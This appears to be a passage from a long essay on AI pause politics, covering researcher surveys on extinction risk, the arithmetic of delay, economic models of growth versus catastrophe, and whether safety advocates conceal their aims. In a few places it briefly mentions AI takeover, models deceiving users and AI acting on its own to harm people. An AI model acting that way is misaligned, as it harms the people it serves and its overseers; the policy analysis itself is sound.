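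Radicals can also give cover to moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights groups received more outside money in the 1950s and 1960s as radical ones became more prominent. Donors apparently preferred the moderates once they had seen the alternative. If AI politics works the same way, Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt makes a disclosure law look reasonable and helps Wiener more than Wiener helps him. An accelerationist may dislike that result as much as a motte-and-bailey, but it isn't one, and it doesn't require the moderates to be dishonest.

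### Hope and fear among AI researchers

Prominent advocates are a small and unusual group, so it helps to know how many ordinary AI researchers both have high hopes for the technology and fear that it could end in disaster. If hardly any did, an advocate who professed both would look more suspicious.

The most useful evidence comes from a large survey of the field. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Alexander reports that the 2024 edition surveyed 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly severe and permanent way. About 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

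The 2023 edition of the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, has detailed figures on the overlap between hope and fear. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading venues. They asked each researcher to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

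Of the researchers surveyed, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48 percent still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, so about a third of all respondents were optimistic overall and also took something like extinction seriously. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome across all respondents was 5 percent.

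Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make people "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Of the respondents, 35 percent preferred slower progress, 27 percent the current speed, and 39 percent faster progress. These answers count against treating an extinction warning as a disguised request to stop. Since 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance and only 35 percent preferred slower progress, roughly a quarter or more must have seen that much danger without wanting AI to slow down.

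Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That figure combines people who want slightly slower development with people who want a halt, so it can't show how many want a halt.

AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 authors for the 2023 survey, and about one in seven of them took part. A reader who commented on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) put the response rate at 15 percent and suspected that researchers who weren't worried had been less likely to open the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about observable characteristics, such as seniority, but they could not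 observe the opinions of people who never answered.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he objected to how the questions were framed, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The answers also suggest that respondents were guessing. In the 2023 survey, 47 percent of one group gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or severe disempowerment from AI of any kind. In another group, which was asked only about cases where humans fail to control AI, 51 percent did, although the narrower danger can't be more likely than the broader one. Some respondents may also have been thinking of disempowerment, which people could survive, rather than extinction. The percentages are therefore better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

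A University College London survey that used a different approach found less concern. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues questioned more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and only 9 percent saw more risks. The survey also included an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" RAi UK's article on the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concluded that the existential threat was not the main worry for most of them.

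These results don't necessarily contradict Grace's, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may well worry more about a more likely risk. In Grace's 2023 survey, the most widespread concern was the spread of false information, which 86 percent called a substantial or extreme concern. Most researchers in both surveys are hopeful about AI. The London results mainly count against the claim that the field is preoccupied with extinction.

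The American public seems to have a similar mix of attitudes. In CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, but most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow the technology down but not stop it.

Advocates who expect great things from AI and also fear it are therefore not unusual, so accusers can't treat the combination as a sign of bad faith. But the surveys do not show that the two attitudes are consistent. People can sincerely hold conflicting views, as many voters do when they want both lower taxes and higher public spending.

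## When a supporter of growth can consistently want a pause

A person who wants faster economic growth can consistently want a pause in AI development. The pause has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by enough to outweigh the progress it delays, and a short calculation shows how large that reduction must be. Economists and philosophers have built fuller versions of this calculation and reached very different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about the danger and about what people value.

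### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a government must either let developers build a powerful AI system now or make them wait. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if they build now and p₁ if they wait. A catastrophe here is something like extinction, after which the future is worth nothing. A future with neither a catastrophe nor a delay is worth 1, and waiting reduces that value by a share c because the benefits arrive later.

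Proceeding has an expected value of 1 − p₀. Waiting has an expected value of (1 − p₁)(1 − c), the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by what is left after the delay. Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − p₁)(1 − c) > 1 − p₀

Dividing both sides by 1 − p₁ and rearranging gives

c < (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

The right-hand side is the largest share of the future's value worth giving up for the delay. When p₁ is small, it is close to p₀ − p₁, so a delay is worthwhile if it reduces risk by more percentage points than the percentage of the future's value it loses. The table applies the rule to three cases in which waiting loses 1 percent of that value.

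| Risk now | Risk after waiting | Highest cost worth paying | Value of proceeding | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 5.3% | 0.900 | 0.941 | Pause |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 0.05% | 0.999 | 0.990 | Proceed |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.900 | 0.891 | Proceed |

One person could give all three answers while valuing progress and survival the same way each time, because only the facts differ. A 1 percent loss is worth accepting to halve a risk of 10 percent, but not to halve a risk of 0.1 percent. If the risk stays at 10 percent because nobody learns anything during the delay, it is still worrying, but it doesn't justify waiting.

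On the situation-dependent view, speed is generally good but should give way when a particular step carries enough avoidable risk. To show that someone with this view is inconsistent for wanting a pause, a critic has to show that the person's own estimates of p₀, p₁ and c favour proceeding. Showing that those estimates are absurd would not establish inconsistency.

### What waiting costs, and what it buys

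The 1 percent in the table is only an example. A real estimate of c has to include the people who would die waiting for cures that advanced AI might have found. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If AI would have saved all of them from its first day, a sixteen-month delay would reduce what people now living stood to gain by about 1 percent.

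The estimate also has to account for rivals. If one country pauses and another overtakes it, the first may lose income and influence, and those losses belong in c. If the country that overtakes it is also less careful, the pause has made a catastrophe more likely, which raises p₁. When p₁ is higher than p₀, pausing would be a mistake even if c were zero.

Waiting may also prolong other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, such as threats from synthetic biology. Delaying it therefore tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise.

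How much a delay reduces the risk from AI itself depends on what people do with the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable models and safety research. The laboratory runs one risk every month that a powerful model is in use, and another each time it trains a stronger one. If it takes the same steps more slowly and safety research achieves nothing in the extra time, each step is as dangerous as before and the monthly risks add up for longer, so the slowdown increases the total risk.

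Gan's worked example uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, including a 75 percent chance that humans lose control of AI if development continues at full speed. Suppose the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original schedule up to a year late, which is roughly the time its closest rival would need to catch up. Because computing power grows fourfold in a year, the late laboratory can do the same capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the risk falls to 8 percent. Customers get nothing for two years and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service.

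By the inequality, a fall in risk from 75 to 8 percent would justify giving up almost three-quarters of the future's value, so on these figures a supporter of growth should strongly want the delay. But the 75 percent is a judgment, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan calculates that if it provides less than about 57 percent of what the example assumes, no policy can both keep the risk near 1 percent a month and finish within the one-year grace period. A regulator would have to commit to either the risk limit or the time limit before knowing how effective the research is.

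### Three economic models

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for growth. In the simplest model in his 2023 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

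Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money. In Jones's model, society should keep using the AI until the multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), the multiple climbs slowly. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds less than the last, as with a standard "risk aversion" coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has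 run a 4 percent risk. If the annual risk is 2 percent rather than 1, the growth rate divided by the risk is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth to 10 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, the gamble is worth taking if the risk of extinction is below 4.9 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the limit rises to 29 percent, because extra money matters less and less as people get richer, while extra years of life can directly offset the risk of losing them.

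This supports accelerationists who stress cures over profits. But Jones does not model delay, and he says it may be best to wait as long as waiting lowers the risk, and only then decide whether to gamble. Someone who would accept a 29 percent risk if they had no alternative should still prefer a short pause that would cut it to 10 percent. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing. With the corrected code, some pause was best in certain cases.

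*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast an economy should adopt a risky technology once it exists. The technology grows more productive every year but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so it is better to start with a few industries and add the rest later.

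Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower in the second case partly because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, and a short delay now has little effect on that benefit.

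Accelerationists have a good answer to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. If people learn by using it, as the founders of Mechanize believe, slower adoption also slows learning. The model is also about adoption, so it supports keeping AI out of power stations for a while more than it supports stopping a laboratory from training a new system. Still, it shows that a planner who cares only about economic output, and has no special fear of risk, can want to go slowly.

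Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, come closer to the accelerationists' conclusion. They point out that standing still isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist, though most discussions of growth and risk assume it is. Suppose present technology carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until someone invents a remedy. If the remedy takes a century, the total risk is nearly 10 percent, and if growth brings it in half the time, about 5 percent. Richer societies are also willing to spend more on safety, as rich countries have done with air pollution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth can increase both consumption and safety.

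*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, presents this work under the heading "Why faster may be safer". That may well be true of technology in general, but in a 2024 draft Trammell and Aschenbrenner specified that they meant a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which everything speeds up together, including vaccines and safety research. They also allowed that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous. Most people who want to pause AI think at least one of these exceptions applies. They can accept the whole model, support faster progress in nearly everything, and still want one kind of research to slow down.

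### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

Nick Bostrom has written both a famous argument for putting safety before speed and a recent argument for hurrying. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) began with a larger estimate of the loss from delay than any accelerationist has offered. If humanity could eventually settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives, even on the paper's most conservative assumptions.

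Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses almost none of their potential value, while extinction loses all of it. In the inequality, delaying a billion-year future by ten years gives a c of one hundred-millionth, so almost any reduction in risk would justify the delay. A utilitarian who counts possible future people equally can therefore strongly favour progress and be willing to wait a very long time for it.

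The conclusion changes if we count only people who already exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom called this the person-affecting view. In 2003 he said that people who hold it should put more weight on speed, because existing people will die of old age if technology comes too late. In 2026 he worked out the consequences for AI.

In the later paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. An average person has about 40 years left. Suppose a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and so give them another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building it raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. The inequality gives the same answer. A permanent ban reduces the risk from superintelligence to zero but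 gives up 1,360 of the 1,400 years, or 97 percent of the value, so it is better only if p₀ is higher than that.

Once Bostrom allows that people can also build it later, the advice is much less reckless. The table gives some of his results for how long to wait. The percentages on the left are the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

| Safety progress per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
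|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| **10%** | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Some of these figures depend heavily on how much people care about later years. With a starting risk of 50 percent and no progress in safety, the best choice is to build superintelligence at once. But if people care 3 percent less about each successive year, the best choice is never to build it, because most of the 1,400 years are then too far off to matter much.

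Bostrom's assumptions about mortality also overstate the harm of waiting. He assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, starting now, so that they have an average of 40 years to live. But by his own count of 170,000 deaths a day, the real figure is about 0.75 percent, since most deaths will come later, when today's young people are old. If only that figure is changed, a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 50 percent a year would justify waiting a little over four years instead of 2.6.

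In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. A pause of a few months to a few years at that stage is often best, and in many cases it is also best to reach that stage sooner. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Both halves of the advice come from the same calculation, though an accuser who found them in separate essays might suspect a motte-and-bailey.

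Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. Research might move to less scrupulous countries or secret military projects. A pause that came too early might look pointless and discredit later ones. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A brief moratorium might also become a permanent ban. Each of these raises c or p₁, so an advocate who ignores them has underestimated the harm of a pause or overestimated its benefit.

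He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and leaves the interests of future generations for another paper. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper in an "informal motte-and-bailey way", moving between a narrow calculation about life expectancy and a vague sense that acceleration is desirable.

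### Speeding up protection

A supporter of growth who dislikes both pauses and gambles can instead support speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Bostrom named this differential technological development. For example, a government might fund faster vaccine development and better air filters before engineering a new virus becomes easy. It might also fund tools that detect when an AI model is deceiving its users, so that they are ready before companies hand models more control. McAleese recommends this approach for reducing every source of existential risk, whether or not delaying AI would help.

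This lowers p₁ in the inequality without adding much to c. People who love technology can also easily support it, since it mostly involves inventing more technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws the same distinction between a programme to slow science down and one that directs effort "towards goals other than its acceleration".

It is hard to tell the two kinds of technology apart. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular products, and the revenue paid for more powerful models. Safety research can therefore speed up the capabilities it is supposed to stay ahead of. More funding will not always let protection catch up, either. If capability research is accelerating because AI does more and more of it, overtaking it might require an impossible increase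 in safety research, and then the only way to get the protection first is to slow capability research down. In that case, differential development and pacing are the same policy, and someone who supports the first has no principled reason to reject the second.

### The people who would die waiting

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, objects to delay because many people now alive are old or ill and would die before medicines from advanced AI reached them. Advocates of a pause often talk about billions of years of human flourishing, but a dying person may reasonably ask why they should give up a chance of treatment for people who do not exist yet.

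The objection is strong and can be decisive. Suppose that AI would end all death on the day it arrived, and that a delay would cut the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. The delay would save about 4 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, on average. But 170,000 people die each day, so if the delay lasted more than 24 days, more people would die during it than it would save.

But AI could also kill people now alive. If a delay cuts the risk that AI kills everyone from 10 to 5 percent, it saves about 410 million of them on average, as many as would die in six and a half years. Someone who cares only about existing people should therefore accept a shorter pause than someone who also counts future generations, but could still support one. In practice, a pause would also cause fewer deaths than this comparison assumes, because new drugs need clinical trials however quickly AI designs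 them, and researchers could keep using existing models if the pause applied only to the most powerful general-purpose ones.

Barnett's objection does show that no single answer suits everybody. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death for a healthy person in their early twenties at no more than 0.08 percent, so waiting a year to halve a 10 percent risk is well worth it for them. An 85-year-old has roughly a 9 percent chance of dying within the year, and would do better to accept the 10 percent risk now. An advocate who tells the 85-year-old that a pause is in everyone's interest is saying something false, although a pause may still be the best policy overall.

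Assigning catastrophe a value of zero also favours delay. Someone who thinks that AI systems might have worthwhile lives, even after replacing humans, would put the value higher. If it were half the value of a good future, the largest loss worth accepting to cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent would drop from 5.3 to about 2.6 percent. Most people would find little consolation for human extinction in the lives of AI systems, but people can disagree about this value without making a mistake in reasoning.

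### Whether AI deserves an exception

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI doesn't need exceptional treatment. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adopted them slowly. They expect humans to stay in control of AI and to learn about its dangers gradually as they use it. They would rather make society better at withstanding accidents and attacks than restrict who can build AI, because they think such restrictions would concentrate power and make failures worse.

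If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, p₀ is low, and ordinary adoption already provides the time to learn that a pause is meant to provide. Proceeding is then the better choice under the inequality. A supporter of a pause can agree with them about growth, survival and the arithmetic, and disagree only about how AI behaves.

Some have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. This objection is more damaging, since a rule is of little use if nobody can estimate the numbers it requires. A supporter of a pause might reply by averaging the estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent should treat it as about 5 percent, and halving that would justify a loss of up to 2.6 percent. But averaging lets anyone justify a pause by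 inventing a high estimate and asking others to give it half the weight. The case for proceeding has a similar problem, because proceeding is wise only if the risk is low or waiting would not reduce it, and nobody has measured either. The sensible response is probably to demand better evidence from both sides and to prefer measures that sacrifice little if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

A related complaint is that supporters of growth who want to pause AI are special pleading, or exempting a favourite case from a general rule without a good reason. Some of them mock the regulations that stifled nuclear power and ridicule the fear of genetically modified food, but call for caution about AI. Opponents of those earlier technologies also said that the one they opposed was different, and they were mostly wrong, so the claim that AI is different deserves some scepticism too.

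The complaint succeeds if the person cannot name the difference or ignores it elsewhere, but fails if they apply one rule to everything, such as moving fast and learning from mistakes except where a single mistake could kill everybody and waiting would make that mistake less likely. Under that rule, a faulty reactor design does not justify a pause, because the harm is serious but local and engineers can improve the next design. Mirror bacteria, organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise, call for the same caution as AI. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create such organisms, asked their colleagues not to. An Australian Treasury lecture on extinction risk (2026) likewise discusses AI alongside bioterrorism, and examines why markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing either.

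The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting research in advance. For most harms AI might cause, that is a good reason to let developers proceed and make them pay for the damage. But liability would not work for extinction, because there would be no court to award damages and nobody to receive them. Someone can therefore consistently support liability for faulty medical software and a pause for superintelligence, although they still have to show that superintelligence is as dangerous as they say.

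### Beliefs that do conflict

A person who says that safeguards don't slow development cannot consistently say that developers must slow down for safety, because slowing down is itself a safeguard. They can avoid the contradiction by specifying which safeguards they mean. Publishing a safety plan, for example, takes a large company almost no time, and they may think it is worthwhile but insufficient. Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus were specific in this way in 2024, when they limited their reassurances to one California bill.

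Someone who thinks present methods will almost certainly lead to catastrophe also cannot consistently claim that modest safeguards are enough. If the chance of catastrophe is 95 percent, an annual audit that halves it still leaves a chance of more than 47 percent, which is not safe. Such an advocate may support audits as a start, or because nothing better can pass, but cannot honestly tell a legislator that audits would solve the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, could consistently predict that the California bill would not stifle progress, but not that it would make AI safe.

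It is also inconsistent to demand a pause now for safety research while insisting that researchers can learn nothing useful until they have a more powerful system to study, because the pause would keep them from getting one. Anyone who believes that safety research depends entirely on such systems should want the pause later, as Bostrom does, unless they have another use for the time, such as negotiating a treaty.

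The last conflict is between supporting the eventual development of superintelligence and setting a condition that nothing could meet. Someone who sets such a condition has to defend a permanent ban, which on Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan would deprive existing people of 97 percent of what they could hope for. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses might one day guide the world through it safely. That would take decades and may never work, but it would give the ban a way to end, so their position is extreme but consistent. An advocate who says "not yet" but can't describe any evidence that would change the answer can't make the same defence.

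## How to test whether the advocates mean it

Someone can hold a consistent view and still misrepresent it. An advocate might calculate that a pause would do more good than harm, then tell a senator only that audits are good for business. Even if every word were true, the senator could be misled about what the advocate wants.

### Four ways of being less than frank

Suppose an advocate wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and he asks a senator who mostly worries about jobs in her state to vote for a bill that requires audits. If he tells her that he doesn't want a halt, or that audits will create jobs when he thinks they won't, he is lying. If he says only true things about audits but steers her away from the subject of a halt because he expects her to vote no if she learns about it, he is withholding his real aim. If he admits that he would prefer a halt and explains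 that he is asking for audits because she might agree to them, he is asking for less than he wants. If he talks about jobs because she cares about them, believes what he says, and answers frankly when she asks about anything else, he is only stressing what his audience cares about.

The charge holds only if the advocates lie or withhold an aim, since its last premise is that they hide their wish for a halt. An advocate who openly settles for less hides nothing, and unions do the same in pay negotiations. Choosing a topic to suit the listener doesn't show bad faith either, as when a dentist warns a teenager about bad breath instead of heart disease.

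Tact can gradually turn into concealment, though. In 2023 someone who had interviewed AI policy workers while evaluating a grant reported that many seemed to fear an AI takeover most. They argued for regulation by pointing to biological weapons instead, because they expected officials to take weapons more seriously. They did believe that the weapons were a real risk. The interviewer did not call this lying but found it worrying, which seems about right. An official who hears only about weapons may pass a law that addresses only weapons and think the problem is solved.

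Asking advocates a direct question should show whether they are being tactful or hiding their views, but two Senate hearings in 2023 show the limits of this test. In May, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Asked again, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world", which is milder than his earlier statement. In March, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had answered a question about the risk from AGI with "I don't know" before recommending tests and audits. Someone who thought they knew Matheny's private views considered this evasive, but an honest expert might also say "I don't know"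 about AGI. Altman's answer looks worse only because he had put his earlier view in writing.

### The complaint from inside

Connor Leahy and Gabe complained about tactical silence in a 2023 essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy runs the AI company Conjecture and has long opposed building more powerful systems, so he had no reason to help accelerationists.

Its main example is the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to add safety measures as its models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe wrote that many safety people praised these policies loudly while privately believing that, in a saner world, all progress towards AGI would stop. When the two asked for a stop, others told them that most of the safety community disagreed. Leahy and Gabe said some heads of AI companies also admitted in private that progress should stop, but kept quiet because saying so would hurt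 them in the race. They attributed "the loudest silence" to Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had promoted the policies.

Leahy and Gabe counted all this as lying because, in their view, hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is a lie whatever the motive. One reader objected that most people would call it misleading and reserve "lie" for false statements. The reader also defended settling for less, giving the example of a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but asks for $15 because it might pass. The reader considered this honest unless the campaigner is dishonest elsewhere about preferring $20. The example is good, but it doesn't fully answer Leahy and Gabe, because they were complaining about people who never mention the $20.

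Other replies disputed the facts. One reader asked whether most people at the organisations the essay attacked believed that all progress should stop, and worried that the essay would present "genuine disagreement" as "secret dishonesty". Someone who often talked to those groups thought that many of them expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10 percent. Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected governments to need clearer evidence first.

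Part of the dispute comes from the phrase "in a saner world". One respondent was happy to say publicly that they would press a magic button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years. Another thought a general pause would be bad policy for actual governments. The same person could believe both, because a magic button works everywhere at once and needs no enforcement. Someone who would press the button but argues for audits may therefore be arguing for the best policy they think is available, so their willingness to press it does not by itself show that they have a hidden agenda.

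Even if Leahy and Gabe were right about everyone they accused, they did not describe a motte-and-bailey. By their account, their colleagues retreated to the modest position and stayed there, and they were angry because these people would not leave it to ask for a halt. The modest position was also that companies could scale safely, rather than that safety helps the economy. So the essay supports the premise about a withheld aim, at least for some people in 2023, but gives accelerationists almost no evidence of the retreat and return.

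### Whether the habit has weakened

In June 2025, Nate Soares of MIRI published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urged people to say what they really believed about the danger, loudly and often, even if they worked in policy. In his experience, listeners treat a worry as sensible if the speaker does. Some people were evidently still holding back their views, or he would have had little reason to write this.

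By the autumn of 2026, people in the safety camp were saying much more in public. Merchant (2026) reported in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. If Coxon was right, many people had been keeping quiet. But he was speaking for thousands of colleagues, and only about their fears.

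In November, the argument over a halt took place in public. Scott Alexander had written a post against what he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the view that companies, employees and countries should stop regardless of what their rivals do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied at length in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). By Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best, doubts that it will happen, and wants careful companies to be ready to do as well as possible without one. Alexander also believes that SURA has become the consensus in his own circles. People in the movement are disputing whether to halt AI alone or together, under their own names and on public websites, so it is hard to argue that they are hiding the idea.

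Grace, who led the large surveys of AI researchers, gives a different picture of what safety people tell one another. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she writes that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure nobody stops it too much. Her acquaintances seem to disagree, and she says the "sophisticated and worldly" position among them is to be very concerned about over-regulation. Some of them also fear that a halt might last for an extremely long time. She finds this odd, and compares it to a burning man refusing water in case he can never get warm again.

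This counts against the charge, because people who only pretended to worry about over-regulation in front of outsiders would have no need to pretend with Grace, who wants AI stopped. Her acquaintances might still be repeating what sounds respectable, and they may be an unusual group. Grace also reports that some people treat the public as a wild god whom it would be dangerous to wake, which gives them a motive to keep their fears among themselves. The habit of keeping quiet has probably weakened most in essays and on social media, where anyone can check what is said. It is harder to know what lobbyists tell legislators in private.

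### "Go ahead"

In September 2026, David Sacks advised Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without the government's help. Because words are hard to trust, his advice is useful as a test of conduct. He explained his reasoning in a Bloomberg interview on September 14, which the Chinese news site ifeng summarised in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). Sacks said that making a safe product is a company's basic duty, and that Amodei and the others seemed to be bargaining with it. He agreed with Lina Khan that companies which release unsafe models could face civil or even criminal cases. He would also accept standards for transparency and audits if the auditors were truly independent. Constantin notes that Sacks had questioned METR's independence.

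Sacks presumably didn't expect anyone to accept his invitation, since he told an interviewer that the fears were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. President Trump, whom he advises, had just rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Even if Sacks was insincere, it is still reasonable to ask why the people who run these companies don't stop if they think they may be building something that kills everyone.

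Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the same reaction in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). An outsider who learns that the builders sincerely believe in the danger but are building at full speed anyway may naturally wonder whether they are "some kind of death cult". Critics with very different politics therefore raise the same challenge, and it deserves a quantitative answer.

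### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to race or slow down. The market for advanced AI is worth 100 points, but only if humanity survives. If both race, they share the market equally and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. If both slow down, they share it equally and the chance falls to 5 percent. If only one slows down, the racer gets 80 points and the other gets 20, and the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent, because one company racing is nearly as dangerous as two.

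The middle column gives the expected payoffs for a company that cares only about its market share. Each payoff is that share multiplied by the chance of survival, so when both companies race, each gets 50 × 0.80, or 40 points. The last column gives the payoffs for a company that also values human survival at 500 points, five times the whole market.

| What happens | Cares only about its market share | Also values survival at 500 |
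|---|---|---|
| **Both slow down** | 47.5 | 522.5 |
| **Both race** | 40.0 | 440.0 |
| **It slows down alone** | 16.4 | 426.4 |
| **It races alone** | 65.6 | 475.6 |

A company that cares about humanity and one that cares only about its customers would both rather slow down together with a rival than race it, and both lose if they slow down while the rival races. Refusing to slow down alone therefore doesn't prove that a company was lying about wanting a slowdown. But calling for a joint slowdown doesn't prove much about its motives either, because a company that cares only about its customers would do the same.

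The two companies would act differently after reaching an agreement. The one that cares only about its share would cheat, since it gets 65.6 points by racing against a slow rival and 47.5 by keeping its word. The one that values survival at 500 points would keep its word as long as it was confident that its rival was slowing down too, since it gets 522.5 points that way and 475.6 by cheating. With these numbers, any company that values survival at more than about 140 points would keep the agreement, while one that values it less would need inspections to do so.

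### What a frightened company should be willing to lose

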